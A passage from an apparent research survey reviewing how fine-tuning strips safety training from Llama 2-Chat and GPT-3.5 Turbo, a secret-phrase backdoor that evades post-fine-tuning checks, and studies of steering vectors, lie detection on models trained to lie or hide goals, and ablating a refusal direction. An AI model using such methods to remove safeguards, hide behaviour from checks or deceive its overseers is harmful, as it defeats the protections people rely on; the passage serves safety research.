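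More than 90% of the outliers that Guan and colleagues first found had extremely short answers. Training on these gave the model an exceptionally high harmfulness score, but it also made the model less useful in general, and its harmful answers tended to be only a word or two long, too short to be of much use to anyone. After correcting for length, the researchers found other outliers that weakened the refusals and left the model able to write detailed answers. Its score on a standard test of conversation still fell from 5.40 to 3.85. Training on random examples lowered the score to 3.61, so most of the loss probably comes from training on so little data. Guan and colleagues criticise an earlier study for relying on sets of 100 examples, since users would be likely to abandon a model that performed this poorly, and they also tested cases closer to normal practice.

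Companies that download a model somebody else has fine-tuned face the same problem without knowing what data was used for the fine-tuning. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes an audit that compares publicly shared models with the chat models they came from. The audit measures compliance with harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusals of harmless requests, and general ability. It includes the last two because a company can easily make a damaged model look safe again by making it refuse too much.

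### The same experiments on a closed model

In every comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more of its safety training than Llama did. The table gives the harmfulness rates that Qi and colleagues measured before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 50 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.3% | 1.8% → 87.0% |
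| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content (highest rate) | 0% → 72.1% | 0% → 87.3% |
| Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

Fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The comparison is weak evidence of whose safety training was better, because the models differ in many ways and OpenAI controls most of the fine-tuning procedure on its servers. But it shows that customers can remove a model's safety training even when its weights are private, if the company sells fine-tuning without strong checks.

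OpenAI screened the training data that customers uploaded, but as far as Qi and colleagues could tell, their examples did not trigger the screening. They then tried other filters on the 100 harmful examples. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, given the grading guide from the safety test, flagged all 100, so screening could have been much better. But no filter they tried flagged the ten examples that teach obedience, and there is no reason a filter for harmful content would reject the Alpaca dataset.

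The researchers also tried to limit the damage by mixing safe examples, in which the model refuses a harmful request, into the training data. With 100 harmful examples and no safe ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 91.8%. The rate fell to 72.1% with 10 safe examples, 26.4% with 50, and 23.0% with 100, which was still more than ten times the 1.8% before fine-tuning. Adding safe examples to the Alpaca dataset helped less. The rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7% with 500 safe examples, and was slightly higher, at 22.1%, with 1,000.

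A company could also test each customer's model after fine-tuning and block it if it fails. Qi and colleagues showed that a customer could get around a simple version of this check by training a model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. Their model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the phrase, which might well pass the check, and 63.3% with it.

The researchers concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. That seems right, with the important difference that OpenAI could still act on the results. The researchers told the company about them before publishing, and it could improve its screening, add safe examples to every customer's data, or withdraw the service. Meta could do none of this for copies of Llama 2-Chat that people had already downloaded, and anyone fine-tuning such a copy can leave the safe examples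 out.

### The largest Llama 2 model for under $200

Qi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues fine-tuned only the two smaller versions of Llama 2-Chat. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned all three, including the 70-billion-weight version, which was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They used LoRA on a quantized model, which reduced memory use enough for the work to fit on a single GPU. Their total budget, including generating the training data, was under $200.

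The researchers wrote their own benchmark, RefusalBench, because they considered AdvBench, an existing set of 520 harmful requests, too repetitive and too narrow. RefusalBench has 783 requests in seven categories of misuse. GPT-4 wrote most of them as variations on requests the researchers had written by hand. The original 70-billion-weight model refused 744 of the 783 requests (95%), while the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6%). The fine-tuned model also refused only 5 of the requests in AdvBench.

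The training data had not covered copyright violations, so the researchers used another 103 requests on that topic to test whether the effect would spread. The fine-tuned model refused 1.9% of all 886 requests, which implies about a dozen refusals among the 103. The effect therefore spread to the new topic, but not completely, and the 0.6% refusal rate on the main test is low partly because the fine-tuning covered that test's topics.

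Fine-tuning did not reduce the model's general ability. Its score on MMLU went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, went from 0.82 to 0.83, changes too small to count as improvements. The researchers also compared fine-tuning with a simple prompting trick that needs no access to the weights. With the trick, the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused between 35% and 55% of the AdvBench requests, while the fine-tuned versions of the smallest and largest models refused none. More sophisticated prompts might have done better than this trick.

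Lermen and colleagues did not publish the altered weights, the training data or the exact method, because they worried that somebody might misuse their model, or repeat the work and misuse the result. Qi and colleagues announced that they would release their code but not the harmful data. They argued that ordinary fine-tuning already causes noticeable damage to safety training, so releasing the code would add little risk.

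*BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion project that removed the safety training from the 13-billion-weight model, also for less than $200 and also without publishing the weights, data or method. It compares this with an estimate of about $553,000 for the computing time Meta needed to train the model, more than 2,700 times as much. By July 2024, the cost of removing safety training from Llama 3 had fallen to a few dollars at most, according to *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024).

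### What a refusal count leaves out

Most of these results concern refusal, which is easy to measure but only loosely connected to harm. Lermen and colleagues and Gade and colleagues both scored AdvBench answers by searching for common refusal phrases, such as an apology followed by "I cannot". Volkov points out that this measure only records an attempt to reply, so a model with a very high attack success rate may produce gibberish.

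Even a fluent answer can fail to do what the user wanted. Lermen and colleagues give an example in which their altered model was asked to write a newspaper article claiming that smoking carries no real health risks. The model wrote the article and invented a study to support it, but it also told the reader twice that smoking is a dangerous habit. If only refusals are counted, this is a complete success for the attacker, because the model did not refuse.

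The researchers knew about the problem, and some of them used better measures. Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 answers that the 70-billion-weight model gave on RefusalBench and add any refusals the phrase search had missed. Gade and colleagues hired three contractors to judge refusals without knowing which model had written each answer, and they disagreed in only 3% of cases. Another evaluator rated each answer as completely unhelpful, moderately helpful or very helpful, to catch cases where the model had done something other than what the user requested without saying so. The altered model's average rating was between moderately and very helpful, while the original Llama 2-Chat's was completely unhelpful. This is fairly good evidence that the altered model produced relevant text, though it depends on one person's ratings.

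None of these evaluators checked whether the answers would work. A contractor can see that instructions are on topic, but not whether someone who followed them would succeed, or would have found the same information with a search engine. Qi and colleagues call their assessment of harm "somewhat conceptual" and say that judging how realistic or serious the harms are would require experts in each field. An unchanged score on a general test such as MMLU makes it likely that the altered model still knows what the original knew, but not that this knowledge is dangerous. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Lermen and colleagues describe the misuse risks from current models as limited in scope.

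### What removal added when base models were public

A different objection is that nobody needed to remove the safety training, because Meta had also released the Llama 2 base models, which had none. Hobbyists had already fine-tuned these into "uncensored" chat models and published the weights. Some critics added that it was unfair to say Meta's safety training had failed when fine-tuning removed refusals, because Meta had probably never meant the training to survive fine-tuning. On this view, Meta wanted ordinary users to have a model that was safe by default, and released the base models for people who wanted something else.

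Gade replied that Meta had held back the 34-billion-weight model because it did not yet meet the company's safety standards, so safety seems to have been one of its main concerns. But a company that cared only about default behaviour would also want to test it before release, so the decision fits the critics' account just as well. The critics are probably right about what Meta intended. The results still matter, because people deciding whether a release is safe need to know what the safety training can and cannot do, whatever its purpose.

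Gade responded to the main objection by agreeing that it was unsurprising that people could train a base model to do anything, but argued that such models are less helpful and less pleasant to talk to than an altered version of Llama 2-Chat. Yang and colleagues similarly said they worked on chat models because base models don't follow instructions well enough in a conversation.

Gade and colleagues tested this by comparing their model with the highest-ranked uncensored model built on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 base model. The uncensored model followed 60% to 80% of the requests, depending on the category. Their own model followed about 99.5% in most categories and 90% for hate speech, and the evaluator rated it more helpful in every category. The result supports Gade's argument, but the models differed in their training data as well as their starting points, so a better-trained model built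 on the same base might have closed the gap.

The Stanford team had turned a base model into a rough chat model for under $600, and Yang and colleagues cite a finding that 1,000 examples are enough to teach a base model to follow instructions. So removing the refusals from Llama 2-Chat, instead of training the base model, saved an attacker a few hundred dollars at most. The attacker also kept Meta's helpfulness training, which included a large number of human comparisons that no hobbyist could afford. For Llama 2 this was the main advantage, but a modest one.

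The objection is much weaker against some of the other results. OpenAI had not published weights for any version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so customers who fine-tuned away its refusals got a model they could not have downloaded. And the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly affects people who chose the chat model because they wanted its safety training, even though a base model was also available.

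Gade also described how removing refusals can help testers measure what a model is able to do. When a chat model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, a tester cannot tell whether it is capable of answering. Removing the refusals and asking again shows whether it is. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, applies this idea to models of many sizes and reports that the difference between the safety-trained and altered versions grows as models get larger. Its test sets are deliberately small and may miss some dangerous abilities, so the measured difference could be too low.

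That trend bears on the reply that Lermen and colleagues considered most important. They expected future models to be much more capable in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, perhaps within a few years, and noted that a developer cannot recall a model that proves dangerous after people have fine-tuned it. Meta's failure to remove the leaked LLaMA from the internet makes the point about recall hard to dispute. The International AI Safety Report, in a passage quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), likewise finds no way to withdraw every copy of a model once the weights are public. Experiments on Llama 2 could not test the forecast about future capabilities.

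If the forecast is right, the existence of base models makes the problem worse. A base model with dangerous knowledge is also dangerous to release, and publishing only the chat version would give very little protection because removing its refusals is so cheap. The release decision then depends on what the model can do when it no longer refuses. Both Lermen and colleagues and Gade and colleagues asked developers to assess the risks from fine-tuning before releasing any weights.

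## 2023 onwards: representation engineering reads and steers concepts inside Llama models

The researchers who used fine-tuning to remove Llama 2-Chat's refusals judged the result by the model's answers. Other groups that year studied the internal activations of Llama models, looking for directions that correspond to concepts such as honesty and steering the models along them. In October 2023, researchers from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and several universities grouped this work under the name representation engineering.

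### The forerunners

The simplest steering vectors need only two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. They multiplied the difference by a constant and added it to the activations while the model continued a different text. Given the words "I hate you because", the unaltered model wrote an insult and the steered model wrote a declaration of love. A similar vector for weddings made GPT-2 XL mention them in more than 90% of its texts, compared with about 2% without steering. In a later revision they also tested Llama 3, where steering reduced the average toxicity score only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.108.

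Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, worked with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA and two chat models built on it, Alpaca and Vicuna. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each attention head in LLaMA, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then picked the 48 best heads and shifted each one's output x while the model wrote its answer:

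x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the direction associated with truth, σ is how much the activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength of the intervention. The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model cannot do well by always answering "I have no comment". Alpaca's score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

On LLaMA itself, the score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting a few sample questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%, and the two methods together reached 51.4%. In a separate comparison, steering along the direction that the probe had learned to separate true from false answers raised LLaMA's score only to 34.8%, while steering along the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer raised it to 42.3%.

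Nina Panickssery began steering Llama 2 models in the summer of 2023, in a training programme for alignment researchers. She worked on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, she took a vector from questions of opinion and found that it also changed a model's score on TruthfulQA, which is about facts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, extended the method to seven behaviours. They wrote each multiple-choice question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference over n questions:

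v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations at the two letters. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the noise that a single pair of prompts would leave. For corrigibility, which here means accepting changes to oneself, the 13-billion-weight chat model gave the matching answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83 and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45.

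Meta had released its base and chat models in pairs, so Panickssery and colleagues could also take vectors from the 7-billion-weight base model and add them to the chat model. These vectors also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. Meta's later training had apparently preserved much of the representation of these behaviours.

### Reading a concept

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed studying concepts directly, as patterns across a whole layer. Circuits research, such as the account of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, starts from a network's parts and works up. Zou and colleagues doubted that this approach would ever explain complex behaviour.

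They begin with stimuli, texts that differ in the concept being studied. To study truthfulness, they put questions with true and false answers into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in the text. Because honesty is something the model does, they study it by giving the model the same text with two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest.

The researchers then run the model and record its activations. For a concept, they usually use the activations at the last token of the template, just before the model generates its judgement. For a behaviour, they use the activations at every token of the answer.

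Next they pair up the activation vectors and subtract one from the other. If the paired texts differ mainly in the concept, so will the differences between their activations. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Zou and colleagues call this direction, the first principal component of the differences, the reading vector v. To score a new text with activation h, they take the dot product:

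score = v · h

Suppose activations had only two numbers and v = (0.8, 0.6). An activation of (2, 1) would score 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and one of (−1, 0.5) would score −0.5.

Between 5 and 128 stimuli are typically enough. Computing v does not require anyone to label the stimuli, which would be useful if a model ever contained information that people could not check. But the analysis does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Zou and colleagues used a few labelled examples to decide this and to choose the layer. The method also finds the largest variation whatever its cause, and they report that a small fraction of runs may do much worse than average because a superficial difference between the stimuli dominates the first component.

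### Controlling a concept

The easiest way to control the model is to add a multiple of the reading vector to the activations, as the earlier researchers had done. In the example, adding v once to any activation raises its score by 1. Projection removes the concept instead:

h′ = h − (v · h / ‖v‖²) v

Applied to (2, 1), this gives (0.24, −0.32), which scores exactly zero. The formula leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

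A fixed vector pushes every input the same way. Zou and colleagues got better results with a contrast vector c, which they computed afresh for each input by running the model with two opposite instructions and taking the difference. This requires more than three times as much computation. To avoid the cost, they trained a small LoRA adapter to imitate the effect by minimising

loss = ‖h_adapter − (h + αc + βv)‖

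Here h is the original model's activation, h_adapter is the activation with the adapter attached, and α and β set the strength. This method trains the model to reach target activations instead of to produce target words, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" applied these methods to many concepts, and two of its results bear on refusal. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat complied with none of a set of harmful requests. Adding a vector for happiness made it comply with all of them, while a vector for sadness had no such effect. Vicuna refused only 16% of harmful requests when they carried an adversarial suffix, a string of text designed to defeat safety training. A reading vector for harmfulness still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones more than 90% of the time. The activations therefore contained the information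 that the request was harmful, so something else must explain why the model complied, a question that research on a refusal direction later took up. Amplifying the harmfulness signal raised the refusal rate to 83%, while the share of harmless requests that the model followed fell only from 98% to 92%.

### Four kinds of evidence

To test how much a direction matters to the model, Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment.

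| Experiment | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Uses the score to predict the concept in new texts | The direction carries information about the concept |
| Manipulation | Strengthens or suppresses the direction and observes the output | The direction can cause a change in behaviour |
| Termination | Removes the direction and measures how much performance falls | The model needs the direction |
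| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, then restores only the direction | The direction is sufficient |

They compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a situation is, in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat. Logistic regression, a common kind of linear probe, gave the most accurate predictions, but adding or subtracting its direction hardly changed the model's text. A direction they took from a word and its antonym predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable loss. The difference between the averages of the two classes did best overall, as it had for Li and colleagues.

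The comparison did not include recovery, and most of the other experiments in *Representation Engineering* test only correlation and manipulation. If manipulating a direction changes the model's behaviour, that does not prove the model ordinarily uses the direction, because a large enough push can produce activations that never occur when the model runs normally.

### TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues based their main argument on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which they scored in three ways. The standard method takes the answer the model gives the highest probability. For the second, a prompting heuristic, they had the model rate how true each answer is by choosing from seven expressions, then averaged the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The third method reads truthfulness from the model's activations. They repeated it with three sets of stimuli, none of which came from the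 test questions.

| Llama 2-Chat model | Standard scoring | Prompting heuristic | Reading activations, three sets of stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0%, 58.9%, 58.2% |
| 13 billion weights | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6%, 53.1%, 54.2% |
| 70 billion weights | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9%, 69.8%, 69.8% |

The largest model's accuracy rose from 29.9% to as much as 69.8%. Asking the model a better question, a method called the heuristic, accounted for 29.3 points of that increase, and reading its activations added only another 6.7 to 10.6. On the 13-billion-weight model, reading activations with one set of stimuli did slightly worse than the heuristic. Reading activations helped most on the smallest model, where the heuristic barely improved accuracy. Standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.3 to 4.6 points.

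Steering also raised the scores under standard scoring. The 13-billion-weight model rose from 35.9% to 42.4% with the reading vector, 47.5% with the adapter and 54.0% with the contrast vector. The contrast vector amplified the internal difference between instructions to answer truthfully and untruthfully, but Zou and colleagues report that simply prompting the model to be more truthful did not improve its accuracy.

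### Truthfulness and honesty

Zou and colleagues define a truthful model as one that avoids false statements, and an honest model as one that asserts what it believes, even if the belief is false. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore lack the knowledge or fail to report it, and an ordinary benchmark cannot distinguish the two cases.

Zou and colleagues attributed the gap between standard scoring and reading activations largely to dishonesty, in which a model knowingly gives answers that deviate from its internal concept of truth. The experiment is good evidence that the activations contain information about which answer is true and that the model's preferred answer often fails to reflect it, but it does not establish dishonesty. Standard scoring measures which text the model assigns the highest probability, and a common misconception may be probable because people often repeat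 it. Calling that a lie requires also assuming that the direction used to read the activations represents what the model believes. The test's labels concern truth, so wherever the model's beliefs are correct, the test cannot distinguish a direction that tracks those beliefs from one that tracks facts.

The lie-detection demonstration comes closer to measuring honesty, because its stimuli are instructions to be honest or dishonest. The reading vector was more than 90% accurate on held-out examples of the same kind. Zou and colleagues then used it on an "uncensored" version of Vicuna with 33 billion weights. They calculated a dishonesty score for each token by reversing the sign of its honesty scores and adding them up over the 20 middle layers.

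In one scenario, the model plays a student who got a D- and has thrown away the teacher's record of the grades. Asked what it would tell the teacher, the model says it would admit to the D-. When the user adds that the student must avoid a bad grade, the model changes its answer to a B+, and the detector responds much more strongly. Even in the first answer, the model gave D a probability of only 39.8%, just ahead of C at 37.3%. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign of potential dishonesty.

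The detector also responded to the phrase "say that I did better" in the first answer, where the model was explaining why it would not lie. Zou and colleagues concluded that it picks up activity associated with the act of lying as well as lies themselves. The second answer is not clearly a lie either. The model described a deception, but it told the user openly that claiming a B+ would be a lie. Zou and colleagues showed the detector on selected conversations, did not measure how often it would raise a false alarm in ordinary use, and left a comprehensive evaluation to future research.

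A better test needs independent evidence of what the model knows. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built such a test for the company's Claude models. They asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 multiple-choice questions neutrally, then again with a hint that the user intended harm, and kept the questions it answered correctly the first time and incorrectly the second. Ignorance cannot easily explain these mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that ignorance is harder to rule out in some of their other tests, where they had trained a model to hide an ability or a goal and could not be sure what it believed.

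### Unreliable steering and side effects

Panickssery and colleagues' own results show some of the difficulties. On the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of sycophantic answers, from 0.63 to 0.60. The refusal vector moved that model's multiple-choice score from 0.78 to 0.86 or 0.56, depending on whether they added or subtracted it. But when they asked the 7-billion-weight model open-ended questions, GPT-4's average rating of how much the model refused was 4.62 both without the vector and with it added, and 4.60 with it subtracted. The two tests used different models, but they suggest that steering that works on multiple-choice questions may not work in ordinary conversation. *SteerCheck* (2026) cites several later studies that found that steering vectors are brittle when the prompts change and that results vary across models and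 methods.

Researchers can now predict some of these failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tests a measure called directional agreement:

agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

Each dᵢ is the difference in activations for one pair of examples, and cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The more the differences scatter in direction, the less well their average v describes each of them, and the less likely steering is to work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering success also correlates, across several model families, with simple measures of how clearly the two groups of activations separate. Researchers can compute these measures before steering, which partly answers the objection but does not help with concepts that fail the check.

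Side effects are harder to avoid. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) connects them to overlap between the directions of different concepts. If the unit vectors for two concepts have a cosine of 0.3, moving an activation 5 units along one also raises its score on the other by 1.5.

Panickssery and colleagues limited the strength of their steering because they found that large multipliers made the text worse. They tested general ability on MMLU questions cut down to two options and found no significant harm. Most vectors caused small changes, but subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.57. Guessing would give 0.5, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Li and colleagues' steering of Vicuna raised its truthfulness from 55.6% to 88.6%, and its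 combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by truthfulness shows that informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%.

Steering against sycophancy can also make a model disagree with users who are right. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) finds this problem with the method of Panickssery and colleagues. Vectors for sceptical personas, which were not derived from examples of sycophancy, also reduced sycophancy but maintained accuracy when the user was right. This suggests that a different vector can avoid at least some of the damage.

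### Comparison with simpler methods

Users can often change a model's behavior by prompting it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each task. A judge model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that strongly expresses the concept still gets 0 if it scores 0 for following the instruction or for fluency.

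In *AxBench*, prompting beat every steering method, and fine-tuning came second. The only steering method that competed with them was a new one that Wu and colleagues trained on examples of the desired output. Representation methods did much better at detecting concepts, and the simple difference between average activations was among the best detectors. Zou and colleagues' methods for reading concepts may therefore hold up better than their methods for controlling them, although *AxBench* did not test their contrast vectors or adapter.

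The benchmark also included sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of them active at once, but they performed poorly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attributed this partly to how Wu and colleagues had chosen the features. When they selected and labelled features using examples, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA. This narrows the gap with prompting but doesn't close it, because prompting had beaten LoRA in the original comparison.

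A fair objection to *AxBench* is that it favours prompting. Its concepts include subjects such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and models can be expected to follow an instruction to mention a bridge. Access to activations should matter most when a model conceals something, because it may then ignore an instruction to be honest. Panickssery and colleagues had also found that steering could add to the effect of a prompt. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat scored 0.79 with a prompt that encouraged corrigibility, and 0.93 when they added the steering vector.

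Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested the harder case, using five settings in which Claude models gave dishonest answers. In three of these, the researchers had trained the models to lie or conceal something. Without any intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt raised it to 65%. Steering also made the models more honest, but by a smaller amount.

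The researchers scored lie detection by the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Showing the model its own answers and asking whether they contained falsehoods gave 0.82, even though some of these models had been trained to lie. The best combination of fine-tuning and prompting reached 0.88, while asking a steered model gave 0.54. Linear probes for truth did badly in the first two settings tested, and the researchers did not pursue them further.

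This is strong evidence against using a simple honesty vector as a general lie detector. It is weaker evidence against steering in general, since Wang and colleagues made their vector from a single pair of examples and tried only a few strengths. They warn that some of the methods might work better with more development, and that honesty may be unusually hard to probe or steer. A sparse autoencoder feature from Claude Haiku 3.5 detected lies perfectly in the multiple-choice setting, though Wang and colleagues had picked it with that setting in mind.

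They also write that probing and steering have been useful in alignment audits of frontier models, in which a developer checks a model for hidden goals and similar problems. So at least one leading laboratory uses these methods on its own systems, alongside prompting and fine-tuning.

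## 2024 to 2026: refusal traced to a direction, and the revisions since

The refusal vector that Nina Panickssery and colleagues made in 2023 hardly changed how Llama 2-Chat answered open-ended questions. Later that year, Panickssery mentored a team that found a more effective one. Their project led to a paper arguing that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses, and researchers have been testing and revising that claim since.

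### The first experiments on Llama 2-Chat

*Refusal mechanisms*, a post from December 2023, describes the project, which was part of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a training programme in Berkeley. Andy Arditi and collaborators worked with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the same form, "Tell me how to make a" followed by an object such as a bomb or a pie. To measure refusal, they compared how strongly the model favoured two ways of starting its answer:

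refusal score = logit("Sorry") − logit("Sure")

A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The harmful requests all had high refusal scores, and the harmless ones had low scores.

The researchers then copied activations, one place at a time, from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one. Meng and colleagues had used a similar method to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts. Unsurprisingly, swapping early activations at the word "pie" made the model treat the request as one about a bomb. But they also found a strong signal, between layers 5 and 15, at a token in the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends. When they swapped the activation at that token, the model still processed the request as one about pies but refused to explain how to make a pie "or any other harmful or illegal item".

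Six attention heads carried most of this signal. For each head, the researchers subtracted its average output on harmless requests from its average output on harmful ones. The six differences were similar, so the researchers averaged them into one direction. Adding this direction made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie, and subtracting it made the model comply with a request about a biological weapon.

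However, Arditi reported in a comment that removing the heads, or replacing their outputs with those from a harmless request, did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The heads were enough to cause refusal, but other parts of the network could cause it without them. This is a good reason to work with the residual stream, where a researcher can remove a direction without knowing which parts of the network produced it.

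### Difference-in-means and projection

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 13 chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families, with up to 72 billion weights. Part of the team continued the project in MATS, another training programme for alignment researchers.

They found the direction in each model by difference-in-means, the method that had done best overall in Zou and colleagues' comparison. It takes the average activation μ on harmful requests and the average activation ν on harmless ones, at the same layer and the same template token, and subtracts:

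r = μ − ν

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference r is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). An activation's dot product with r̂ measures how far it extends along that direction, which is 6.4 for the harmful average and 1.4 for the harmless one.

Directional ablation removes this component with the projection that Zou and colleagues had used, which is simpler for a unit vector:

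h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

The activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is zero. Arditi and colleagues removed this component at every layer and every token, so no later layer could write the direction back into the residual stream. In a real model, this removes only one dimension out of thousands.

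The opposite intervention adds r to the activations at one layer. In the example, (2, 1) becomes (5, 5), and its component along r̂ rises from 2 to 7.

### The two causal tests

In the first test, Arditi and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusal rates, and Llama Guard 2 classified many of the new answers as unsafe, so the models were producing harmful content as well as omitting refusal phrases. In the second test, the researchers gave the models 100 harmless requests, which the unaltered models normally answered. Adding the direction made the models refuse these too.

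Zou and colleagues call the first kind of test termination and the second manipulation. Most of the earlier steering experiments had lacked a termination test. Removing a component is a gentler change than adding a large vector, and if a behaviour disappears when the component is removed, the behaviour probably depended on it.

This argument works only if removing the direction leaves the rest of the model intact, since a badly damaged model might also stop refusing. Arditi and colleagues checked this with a permanent weight edit that has the same effect as directional ablation. The table gives scores before and after the edit for the largest Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models they tested. ARC is a set of science exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

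| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion weights | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |

The first three scores barely changed, but TruthfulQA fell in both models and consistently in the other families. Arditi and colleagues pointed out that many of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. A model that has lost its tendency to refuse might plausibly answer such questions differently. However, later work found that part of the drop comes from how Arditi and colleagues estimated the direction.

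### Llama 2's system prompt and other limits

Llama 2-Chat's default system prompt, a long text that the developer puts before the conversation, instructed the model to be helpful and avoid harmful content. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the 7-billion-weight model with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without the system prompt and 22.6% with it. The Qwen models showed no such gap.

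Arditi and colleagues left this difference unexplained. Llama 2-Chat may be able to refuse a request by following a written instruction, without relying on the refusal direction. If so, the direction accounts for the refusals that Meta trained into the weights but not for those that come from instructions in the prompt. Whatever the reason, a single direction does not explain most of this model's refusals in its default setting.

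The paper lists several other limits. The results might not hold for larger or proprietary models. The researchers chose the direction heuristically, generating a candidate for every layer and template token and keeping the one that worked best on a separate set of requests. They also found that an adversarial suffix that defeats safety training suppresses the refusal direction, but they studied only one suffix on one model.

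The most important limit is that it is unclear what r represents. Arditi and colleagues called it a refusal direction because of what it does, but acknowledged that it might instead represent harm or danger, or nothing that has a simple description. The harmful requests in their data are also the ones that the models refuse, so subtracting the average for one set of requests from the average for the other cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. The guess in the 2023 post was harmfulness. It proposed that the early layers work out what the task is, the next layers compute whether it is harmful, and later layers use both to write the answer.

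### Many directions that work

Finding one direction that controls refusal does not rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, using gradients instead of subtracting averages. Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

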